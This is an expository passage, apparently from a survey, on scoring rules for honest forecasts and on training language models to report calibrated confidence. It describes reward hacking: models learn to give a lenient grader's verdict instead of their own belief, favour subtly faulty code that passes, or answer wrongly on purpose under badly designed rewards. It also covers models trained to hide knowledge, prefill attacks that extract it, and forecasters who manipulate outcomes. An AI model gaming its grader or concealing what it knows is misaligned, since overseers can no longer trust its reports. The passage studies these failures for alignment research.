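Competition is another remedy for *performative* forecasts, which influence what they predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one gains only what another loses. This gives a forecaster less reason to steer the asker to an easy question, which would be easier for its rivals too. In a toy environment, models trained on a zero-sum objective didn't learn to manipulate outcomes, even where manipulation was advantageous. Zero-sum training also stopped a model that had already learned to manipulate outcomes, faster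 and more thoroughly than taking away the reward for manipulation did.

### A stake in the decision

In all these cases the forecaster cares about the decision only because it affects the score, but forecasters often have their own preferences about the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier describes a company's strategy chief who asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product. The division head would gain influence if the company developed it.

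Suppose the company will go ahead if the reported chance of high demand is at least 50%, and will learn the true demand either way. The division head believes the chance is 40%, and values the go-ahead at 0.2 points of score. Honestly reporting 40% gives an average score of 0.76. Reporting 50% gives an average score of 0.75 plus 0.2 from the go-ahead, for a total of 0.95.

Boutilier solves this by subtracting the expert's private benefit from the payment. If the company deducts 0.2 whenever it goes ahead, the lie is worth only 0.75. He proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision taken. The expert doesn't need to know the company's threshold in advance, as long as the company promises to make the deduction. Keeping the threshold secret instead of making the deduction would weaken the temptation to lie but not remove it.

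The company will rarely know the private benefit exactly. If it knows each possible benefit to within a range of width δ and always deducts a fixed value in that range, such as the midpoint, Boutilier shows that the expert can gain at most δ by lying. Under the quadratic score, a report that is off by d lowers the expert's expected score by d², so with δ = 0.01 the expert would never move the report by more than 0.1. Such a lie changes the company's decision only if it moves the report across the threshold, where the company is nearly indifferent between its choices. Boutilier therefore suggests making the score penalize errors most heavily around the thresholds where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

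### When money is worth more in some states

Rain forecasters can't influence the rain, but they may still care about it. A farmer who gains $1,000 from rain gains it whatever they report, so the gain alone doesn't affect which report is best. But if the farmer needs money more in a dry year, the best report may no longer match their true belief.

Suppose the farmer believes in a 70% chance of rain, but an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them if it stays dry. They choose the report r that maximises

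0.7 × S(r, 1) + 0.3 × 2 × S(r, 0)

where S is the score. These are the expected scores of someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.6, or, once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, with a 54% belief in rain. Under any strictly proper score, the farmer's best report is therefore 0.54.

An asker who hears "54%" can't tell this farmer from a forecaster who believes 54% and values money equally in both cases. No other payment formula can separate them if the payments are too small to change how much the farmer needs money. Probability and the value of money enter the sum only as a product, so the asker can infer the product but not its two parts. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed this problem in 1988. A 1995 paper by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra drew the pessimistic conclusion in its title, *The Impossibility of Experimental Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities*. The asker needs to know the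 forecaster's stakes, or find a forecaster who has none. Even then, the outcome could affect how much the forecaster enjoys the money.

Dislike of risk also distorts reports. Suppose a forecaster values a payment at its square root, believes the chance of rain is 70%, and receives 1 − (r − y)². Their best report is about 65%, because a report closer to 50% makes the two possible payments more equal. Experimenters can correct for this by paying in lottery tickets, so that the score becomes the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who prefers a better chance of the prize then wants the highest expected score, however much they dislike risk. But the farmer who values the prize twice as much in a dry year would still report 54%.

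David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested the lottery method in an experiment published in 2022. They told participants the objective probability of an event and then asked them to report it, so a false report couldn't be due to a different belief. When participants had full information about the payments, more than 40% of their reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the payment information. The quadratic score does little to discourage small departures from the truth, since reporting 60% instead of 70% lowers the chance of the prize by only one percentage point. The participants faced an unfamiliar payment formula in a laboratory, and professional forecasters with years of feedback might do better.

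### Playing to come first

Forecasting contests usually give prizes to the top scorers, which changes what an entrant should report even if each answer receives a strictly proper score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, illustrate this with a long series of coin flips. Before the series starts, a hidden fair coin decides whether every flip will land heads with probability 2/3 or with probability 1/3. Entrants must forecast all the flips in advance, so the honest probability of heads is 1/2 for each one. These are the average logarithmic scores per flip:

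| Report for every flip | If the flips favour heads | If the flips favour tails | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecast has the best expected score. But if all three entrants compete over enough flips, the honest one almost always comes second, and each of the others wins about half the time. A forecaster who cares only about winning should therefore report 2/3 or 1/3.

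Letting entrants forecast the whole sequence at once would narrow the gap but not close it. An honest entrant could then say that the flips are equally likely to favour heads or tails. Over a long series, this entrant would still lose to whichever rival guessed the bias correctly, but only by about 0.69 points in total, however many flips there were.

Real questions share hidden causes too. In September 2024, many questions about American politics and economics in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A forecaster who treated one result as certain had about an even chance of appearing exceptionally accurate. The winner of a 2022 contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. The winner also considered how many competitors were likely to give similar forecasts, since a forecaster gains little by being right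 alongside everyone else.

Paleka and colleagues warn that tests of language models could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Developers who compare many models and keep the one with the best score may pick one that was overconfident and lucky. It is unclear whether current models make such correlated bets, since their answers to related questions are often inconsistent. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models over several separate periods and moving the date of the forecasts each time, so that a single election can't decide the ranking in all of them.

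## Training AI systems on a grader's labels

Some developers now use proper scoring rules to train language models. The model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is correct. A grader then marks the answer right or wrong, and a formula turns the stated probability and the mark into a reward. The grader can be a person, a program that compares the answer with a stored one, or another language model. Machine-learning researchers call the grader's mark the *label*.

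The label is the scored outcome here, and whether the answer is actually correct is a hidden fact. The best report is therefore the probability that the grader will mark the answer right. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability p of being correct. Suppose also that the grader passes a correct answer with probability b and an incorrect one with probability a. The best report is then

m = pb + (1 − p)a.

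If the grader never errs, m equals p. Otherwise, m equals p only when the chance of wrongly failing the answer, p(1 − b), is the same as the chance of wrongly passing it, (1 − p)a.

Training raises the probability of reports that earned more reward, so over many examples the model's reports move towards those with the highest average reward, whether or not the model wants the reward.

### Code with faults that the grader misses

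Suppose a model gives a program it wrote a 0.1 chance of being correct, and any fault would be subtle. The grader passes all correct programs and 90% of subtly faulty ones, so the chance of a pass is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Under the quadratic reward 1 − (r − y)², where r is the model's report and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a report of 0.91 earns 0.918 on average. The honest report of 0.1 earns 0.262, which is lower by 0.656, the square of the difference between 0.91 and 0.1.

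Label errors unrelated to the program distort the best report much less. Suppose the grader is always right, but a clerical problem flips 10% of the labels at random. The best report for the same program is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

| Model's probability that the program is correct | Best report with the lenient grader | Best report with random flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
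| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Random flips pull every report towards 0.5 but never past it, so the best guess between "correct" and "faulty" stays the same, as with the home test. With the lenient grader, the best guess is always "correct", even when the model is certain that a program is faulty.

A developer who knew the error rates could undo either distortion, as the patient did with the home test. But the lenient grader's error rate depends on the kind of fault. Suppose a second program also has a 0.1 chance of being correct, but the grader would catch any fault in it. The best report is then 0.1. The correction that turns the first program's 0.91 back into 0.1 would turn the second program's 0.1 into −8.

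The usual check on a model's probabilities would not reveal the problem. Developers group answers with similar stated probabilities and compare those probabilities with the share the grader passed. Among programs like the first one, the model reports 0.91 and the grader passes 91%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though, if its beliefs are accurate, only a tenth of those programs work.

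### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Developers usually train models to reason by paying 1 for an answer marked right and 0 for one marked wrong. A model then loses nothing by guessing, or by sounding certain about the guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this payment. With q for the stated confidence and y for the label, the reward is

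y − (q − y)².

Since y is always 0 or 1, this equals 2qy − q², the payment that gave the doctor a reason to recommend the better treatment and describe it accurately. Here it rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to pass and stating that answer's probability m of passing. Doing both earns the model m² on average.

The first term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and earn the highest possible reward, much as the doctor could gain by steering the patient to the more predictable treatment. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, saw this happen. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), with several rewards and measured how often its answers were right. These are the results on questions from which the researchers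 had removed some of the supporting text:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Label and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Label and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Label and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty changes the expected reward from m² to m(2m − 1), which is negative when m is below a half. A model that is less than 50% sure then earns more on average by answering wrongly on purpose. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%, and accuracy fell further. Some of the trained models stopped attempting questions and answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

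Tan and colleagues prove that a proper score avoids this problem if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. The harm from breaking this condition is harder to predict. The doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to zero on another.

Damani and colleagues trained a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a data set whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They trained it separately on 15,000 maths problems. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers.

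| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error on the trained task | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, label only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, label and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths, label only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Maths, label and Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The penalty greatly improved calibration and barely reduced accuracy. The errors were still large on unfamiliar tasks, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

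With an unreliable grader, this reward would distort the model's answers as well as its confidence. Suppose the model can write a program that has a 60% chance of being correct, and any faults would be obvious to the grader. The grader would pass it with probability 0.6, so its expected reward is 0.6², or 0.36. The subtly faulty program from before has only a 10% chance of being correct, but the grader would pass it with probability 0.91, so its expected reward is 0.91², or 0.83. The reward would train the model to write the worse program and report 91% confidence in it.

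### What supplies the label

How much a grader's errors matter depends on where the labels come from. For maths, Damani and colleagues used a program that checks whether two expressions are equal. They found that its mistakes could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. For these problems, the reward comes very close to eliciting the probability that the answer is correct.

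For HotpotQA, an answer counted as right only if it matched the stored answer exactly. The best report is then the probability of a match, which is lower than the probability of being correct if the model might word a correct answer differently. Several other methods also get their labels from known answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the same two terms and adds the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach to several possible answers at once, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) looks for an alternative to having the model write its confidence as a number.

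Exact matching can be a long way from correctness. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people judge 141 answers that two language models gave to questions from three standard data sets, including HotpotQA. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. If a model couldn't tell which correct answers would fail to match, and was 90% sure of its answer, it would do best to report 0.9 × 0.58, or about 0.52. (A model trained on exact matches would probably learn the expected wording, which would narrow the gap.)

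Feng and colleagues studied how developers choose between a model's raw confidence and adjusted versions of it. When exact matching was used to label the answers, the adjusted versions it favoured had a Brier penalty 0.239 lower than the raw confidence. When people labelled the answers, the same versions had a penalty 0.103 higher. The comparison can flip when exact matching marks a correct answer wrong because of its wording. For one such answer, the raw confidence was 1 and the adjusted confidence was 0.72. The wrong label gives penalties of 1 and 0.52 respectively, while the right label gives 0 and 0.08. When the researchers repeated the study with new questions, the adjusted confidence was again worse by human judgment, but only by 0.017, which could be chance.

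### Labels from events that have happened

Forecasts of public events are closest to the original rain example. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about the news, such as whether US consumer prices would rise by at least 4% in a year. They gave the model only articles published before a cut-off date. A separate system, without access to the forecast, decided the outcome from later articles. The best report is the probability that this system records a "yes". That should be very close to the probability of the event, because the researchers dropped questions that had no clear answer.

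Training with five strictly proper scores produced models that differed, even though all five scores have the same best report in theory. On 965 new questions, the calibration error was 0.110 before training, 0.043 after training with the logarithmic score and 0.057 with the Brier score. It was 0.095 with a score that penalises errors most heavily near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per score, so small differences may not mean much. Differences are possible because a strictly proper score determines only the best report, and a model may not reach it in 200 training steps.

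A forecaster that can look things up can also improve by searching better. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search an archive of news articles before forecasting events from the betting site Polymarket. The best report is the probability of the event given what the model found, so the reward encourages both better searching and honest use of the results. On Brier's original scale, the average penalty on new events fell from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for giving every option the same probability. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the Brier penalty in live training, where the reward arrives after the real event has happened, and the model's forecasts also improved over eight days of training.

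Ye and colleagues also show that a detail of the training procedure can change which report is best. GRPO, a popular training method, samples several reports for the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each report's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which depends on whether the event happened. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's reports cluster around 10%. Small differences between reports change the quadratic reward about nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. The division removes this difference, so the event counts for only a ninth as much as it should. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training then pushes the reports towards 1.2% instead of 10%, and the target falls further as the reports fall. Ye and colleagues, Turtel and colleagues, and Damani and colleagues all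 leave out the division.

### Labels from another model

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long text. Because there was no stored answer for each sentence, a language model judged whether it was true by comparing it with Wikipedia pages or search results. In one version the judge was GPT-4o. In the version trained with a logarithmic reward, the judge was a copy of the model itself, because calling GPT-4o for every sentence would have cost too much.

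The model's best report here is its expected value for the judge's verdict. The judge's evidence helps because it lets the label depend on facts the model didn't have when it wrote the sentence. But if the judge tends to misread the evidence predictably, training rewards confidence in sentences that benefit from the misreading. A judge that is a copy of the model may be especially likely to make mistakes that the model can predict.

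The models' ratings improved, with calibration error falling from 24.1% to 4.2% on biographies of people they had not trained on. GPT-4o supplied the labels for this test, so the figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, though Zhang and colleagues also had people check some of its verdicts. Damani and colleagues also used a language model to grade several of their tests on unfamiliar tasks, and gave it the stored answers.

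A label can also come from the model's own answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a main reward that compares the model's stated confidence with how consistently it makes the same claim when it answers a question several times. Under this reward, a model that names the same wrong birthplace every time should report a confidence close to 1. Liu and colleagues intend this, because they want the stated confidence to match the model's internal confidence. They add separate rewards for accuracy and for calibration against the facts.

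*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, measures how well a model predicts "external verifier acceptance" of its proofs. The paper is unusually explicit about this label, noting that a stronger claim about the proofs themselves would need labels from experts. A model can have a small calibration error on this test without any idea which proofs will pass. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of about 2%, but the verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs, so a model can achieve an error this small by giving every proof a very low confidence.

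### One belief behind many answers

All this assumes that a language model has a definite belief to report. Its stated probability might instead be a plausible-looking number unrelated to how it acts. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this assumption in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by checking whether a single number could account for a model's answers to many questions about the same event.

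Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had the higher average result. For each case, they asked the models 16 separate questions. One called for a probability as a number, and two called for a likelihood from a list of options. The other 13 called for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient, or whether to accept a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise.

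Their statistical model gives each case one unknown number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. Stated probabilities scatter around z. For each decision, the chance of a "yes" rises with z:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive. Each question has its own α and β, which are the same for every patient or game. After fitting these on some cases, Smolin and Wilder turned to new ones. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. If the answers had little in common, the predictions would be poor.

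The measure of success was how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, which would happen half the time by chance. For the most capable of the nine models, they did so 80% to 95% of the time. Giving each case a second unknown number didn't improve the predictions.

Smolin and Wilder predicted each of the other answers from the stated probability alone, and then from all the remaining answers. In the best models, the stated probability achieved over 90% of the full set's improvement over chance. It predicted the behaviour of weak models much less well.

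Weaker models' decisions also changed with how the choice was described. The bet above should appeal to anyone who gives the disease more than a one-in-three chance, so it should lead to the same decisions as a rule to screen patients above a 33.3% risk. But weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the most capable models in the study.

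A model's belief can also change from one attempt to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Someone who asks again in a new conversation may therefore get an honest report of a different belief.

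For observable events, a capable model's stated probability is a good summary of the probability that guides its decisions. The study didn't reward the models for their reports, so it doesn't test whether they would still report that probability if a different answer were rewarded more. Every case also had a recorded answer, such as the patient's disease status or the player's role in the game, so the study doesn't settle what happens with hidden facts.

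Smolin and Wilder's method doesn't need those recorded answers to infer z, so a researcher could ask the same kinds of questions about whether a program contains a subtle fault. Accurate predictions of the model's answers would show that they depend on one number, but not what that number measures. Suppose training with the lenient grader has led a model to treat "correct" as "likely to pass". For the program with a 0.1 chance of being correct, it would state a probability of 0.91, recommend releasing the program, and accept a bet that gains 1 point if the program is correct and loses 9 if it isn't. A model that really gave the program a 91% chance of being correct would give the same answers.

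## From checkable questions to questions nobody can check

A developer who knows that a grader misses subtle faults can leave the difficult programs out of training. If experts can judge every remaining program with confidence, the labels are right, the honest report on each program scores best, and training pushes the model towards it. But the developer also wants the model's opinion of the programs that nobody can judge. These have no labels, so the model's reports on them can't be scored. The developer can only hope that a model that learned to answer the easy questions truthfully will also report what it believes on the hard ones. Researchers call this kind of carry-over *easy-to-hard generalization*.

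### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues examine this hope in an automated version of the vault with the diamond. A *predictor* takes the start of a camera recording and a plan for operating the vault's equipment, and predicts the rest of the recording. If thieves are going to put a fake in front of the camera, a good prediction has to allow for that, so the predictor's computation must contain this information somewhere. The developers then add a *reporter*, a second output that shares this computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on simple scenes where people can tell what happened.

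Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the plan and the recording to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | "There" | "There" |
| Thieves take it in full view | "Gone" | "Gone" |
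| Thieves take it and leave a perfect fake | "Gone" | "There" |

If training contains only the first two situations, the reporters give identical answers, so they get the same score under every scoring rule. But if a human labeller ever makes a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores higher than the direct translator.

Translating the predictor's concepts into human ones may also be difficult. The predictor might represent what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in terms such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". Christiano and colleagues call this problem *ontology identification*. It is easy in this example, but they worry about predictors whose internal concepts have no short explanation in human terms.

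### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem with *causal influence diagrams*, in which circles stand for facts, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a decision means that the agent sees the fact before deciding. Any other arrow means that one thing directly influences another. In their weather example, arrows run from the sunshine to the instrument readings, and from the readings and the question to the AI's answer. Arrows also run to the reward from the readings and the answer, but not from the sunshine.

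If the AI starts to receive reports from a hotter country, or the wind gauge jams, the probabilities at one circle in the diagram change and the effects spread along the arrows. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that specifies how to answer under every such change. The agent is *robustly capable* if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward under all these changes.

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the value the agent considers most probable, given what it has seen. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they make a mistake and the referee repeats it for lack of better information, the referee is honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who has a false picture of how the world works, for example one who wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes and so overrules a correct call.

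Theorem 4.1 rules out both causes of error by assuming that what the agent sees is enough to settle the right answer and that the agent is sufficiently capable. Under these conditions, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that loses very little reward under a wide range of changed conditions must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. Given the evidence, the right answer has a true probability of 1, so an agent whose probabilities are off by less than a half gives that answer a probability above a half, making it the agent's best guess.

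The theorem requires the evidence to settle the answer, which is a demanding condition. The doctor's examination of a cough may leave real doubt about its cause, and then even a perfect doctor will sometimes give an honest answer that is wrong. The theorem also assumes that the answer affects nothing except the reward, which excludes forecasts that start bank runs. Friedl and colleagues point out that a forecaster can benefit from honesty even without these conditions, provided that only correct answers earn a reward.

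### When the grader makes learnable mistakes

In practice, the reward depends on whether the answer matches an evaluator's verdict. Friedl and colleagues call the evaluator's mistakes *learnable* if, for at least one training question, the most likely verdict given what the agent sees differs from the most likely truth.

The lenient code grader makes learnable mistakes, because the most likely true label for the subtly faulty program is "faulty", while the grader's most likely verdict is "correct". The random label flips aren't learnable in this sense, because they don't change the best guess.

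By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the evaluator would give. (It is like the human simulator, except that the evaluator may be a machine.) The proof is that the reward is highest when the answer matches the evaluator's verdict, so an agent that always earns the highest expected reward must give the most likely verdict, even when it believes something else.

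This is the argument about scored outcomes applied to answers instead of probabilities, and its strength depends on the word "every". It may not apply to an agent that falls slightly short of the highest reward. If the grader makes a learnable mistake on one question in a thousand, a model that always answers honestly loses at most 0.001 of its average reward, and training may not remove such a small loss. The proof also covers only the conditions that occur in training. An agent might copy the grader's mistakes there and still answer honestly elsewhere, although nothing in its training would favour that.

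### What perfect grading leaves open

Theorem 5.2 covers the more hopeful case where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. It also assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between all agents that are robustly capable in training. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof uses two possible agents, one that tries to give the true answer and one that tries to give the evaluator's answer. In training the two answers always agree, so both agents earn the full reward. Outside training the answers sometimes differ, and the second agent is then wrong. Since the method may produce any agent that earns the full reward in training, it may produce the second one.

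The argument depends almost entirely on indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, *for all the developers know*, it may output either. This definition is already close to the conclusion. The proof adds that the evaluation simulator is among the agents that pass.

"May output" is also much weaker than "will output". The theorem would apply whether the developers believed that training had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the simulator or a 99% chance. Because the theorem gives no probability, developers can't use it to judge how worried to be.

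The broader version of the result in the paper's abstract is that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. But a method can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent between models with the same score. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, and it reaches some of these models more easily than others. If someone proved that it always reached the honest agent first, the theorem would no longer apply, even though the training would still depend only on behaviour. Nobody has proved anything like this, so for current methods the theorem correctly describes what developers can guarantee from scores alone.

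The remaining premises are easier to accept. Most human evaluators would make mistakes on some questions outside the training set. The assumption of perfect grading in training favors the optimist. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. This sets aside ontology identification, so it may also make the problem easier than it really is.

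### How the problem differs from paying a forecaster

Friedl and colleagues see two differences between their problem and the theory of scoring rules. The first is that scoring rules and auctions take the agent's goals as given and make honesty the best way to achieve them in a particular situation. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object. Training, however, is supposed to shape a model's goals so that it later answers honestly without any payment.

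The other difference is that scoring rules apply to reported probabilities, while Friedl and colleagues want plain assertions such as "The sun is shining". This seems minor, since a score can also elicit a best guess from a finite list of answers.

The difference about goals matters more, and it limits both theories. A strictly proper score on the easy questions doesn't guarantee honesty on the hard ones, since a human simulator earns the same score as an honest model. A model may still answer the hard questions honestly without being scored on them, depending on how it learned to answer the easy ones.

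### Does learning favour the honest reporter?

Christiano and colleagues note that a human simulator must contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. Training could therefore produce the translator if learning favours simple solutions or if developers penalise complexity.

They test such ideas by looking for a conceivable case in which the idea fails. This one fails if the predictor is so large and detailed that the dictionary is longer than the model of a person, because the penalty would then favour the simulator.

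A penalty on computing time looks better, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The penalty fails if working out what a person would conclude takes little computing time. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of training questions could make this take long enough for the penalty to work.

Another proposal penalises reporters that rely on the predicted recording, which the predictor computes last. The translator could detect a theft earlier, from the predictor's prediction of the theft itself. But if the robber rigs the camera perfectly before deciding whether to steal, the predictor can determine that a person will believe the diamond is safe before it determines whether the diamond *is* safe. If the robber then steals the diamond, a reporter that answers as soon as either fact is clear would wrongly report that it is safe.

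The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a reward for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator's answers would vary less, because it ignores everything that doesn't show up in the recording. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the recording.

These counterexamples rule out guarantees, but they don't show that a human simulator is the likely result in practice. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

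Experiments can test the narrower question of whether learning itself favours correct answers over incorrect ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one made by an error generator. Krestnikov compared the probability a model assigned to the correct solution with the total it assigned to all the wrong solutions the generator could have produced. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training data would assign the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

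In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed one consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. A further experiment, on models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, kept the same set of possible errors but changed how errors were selected from it for the training data. When the models could learn the selection pattern, the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to about 43%.

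A grader's misconceptions are more like a consistent rule than random slips, so these results suggest that learning alone won't filter them out, which fits Theorem 5.1. The experiments provide less evidence about Theorem 5.2, where the training labels contain no errors. Krestnikov's models also began with no knowledge, whereas a developer usually starts with a large model already trained on a great deal of text.

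### Better graders, real and described

Developers can also look for labels that a human simulator would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person operate the vault and try to fool another. If the operator exploits one of a hundred known weaknesses in the camera's software, the observer may not think of that weakness, but the operator knows what happened and can supply the right label. A reporter that imitates the fooled observer then loses points.

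A reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, loses no score. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could extend what the human operator understands, but the reporter could then imitate a person with assistants. Christiano and colleagues doubt that human understanding, even with such help, could always keep up with what a predictor learns using a similar amount of computation.

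In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead suggest that if a model is going to imitate its evaluator, developers can describe the evaluator in each training prompt and later describe an ideal one.

One of their experiments used one-digit addition. A user proposed a sum, and the model had to call it correct or incorrect. If the sum was wrong, saying so earned 1, while agreeing earned s, the evaluator's "suggestibility", which varied between 0.5 and 1.5. Lying therefore earned more than telling the truth whenever s was above 1. If s was equally likely to be anywhere in that range, a model without access to s would lose nothing on average by agreeing with every sum.

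After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator's suggestibility was 0%. They compared it with a model trained without descriptions and one trained with shuffled descriptions:

| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages for correct descriptions combine two different outcomes. The model learned to follow the description in six of the nine training runs and kept agreeing with the user in the other three.

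The other experiment trained a model on political articles written from four partisan viewpoints, each with a description of its viewpoint, and then asked it for "UNBIASED" writing. The model treated opposing sides even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without the descriptions and 82.0% for the original model before this training. The descriptions reduced the damage from biased data but didn't eliminate it. Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication because another language model did the grading, and it came from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles.

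Both experiments use questions that someone can check. In the addition task, the truth scored higher than agreement whenever s was below 1, so the model had plenty of practice at being truthful for strict evaluators. For a fact that nobody can check, the model would have to extrapolate from fallible evaluators to a perfect one it has never encountered. It might instead produce what people would *expect* a perfect evaluator to say.

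### Looking inside the model

A reporter's answers are evidence of what it believes, and so is the computation that produces them. Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, so a training method that examines the computation can score them differently. The simplest tool for this is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network, with weights that researchers fit so that the sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.

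Some early evidence came from "quirky" language models, which researchers had trained to make errors in marked contexts. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose found that linear probes could recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. Friedl and colleagues suggest testing new methods on benchmarks like the measurement-tampering ones that Fabien Roger and co-authors published in 2023. The task in those benchmarks is to tell whether good readings reflect a good outcome or interference with the sensors, as with the camera in the vault.

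A model's behaviour can also reveal information that it denies having. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying it. One, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers tried many ways to help a second model guess the secret. The most effective were *prefill attacks*, in which the researchers write the opening words of a reply and the model continues it. But they could check every guess because they had planted the secrets themselves, and nobody can check guesses about a fact that is truly hidden.

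Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, studied what happens to a model's beliefs when its training contradicts them. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on answers at five levels of wrongness, in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Afterwards it gave similarly wrong answers to new questions in the same field, but when offered a choice of answers, it still gave the true one a higher probability. A developer would hope to detect this gap between a model's statements and its beliefs.

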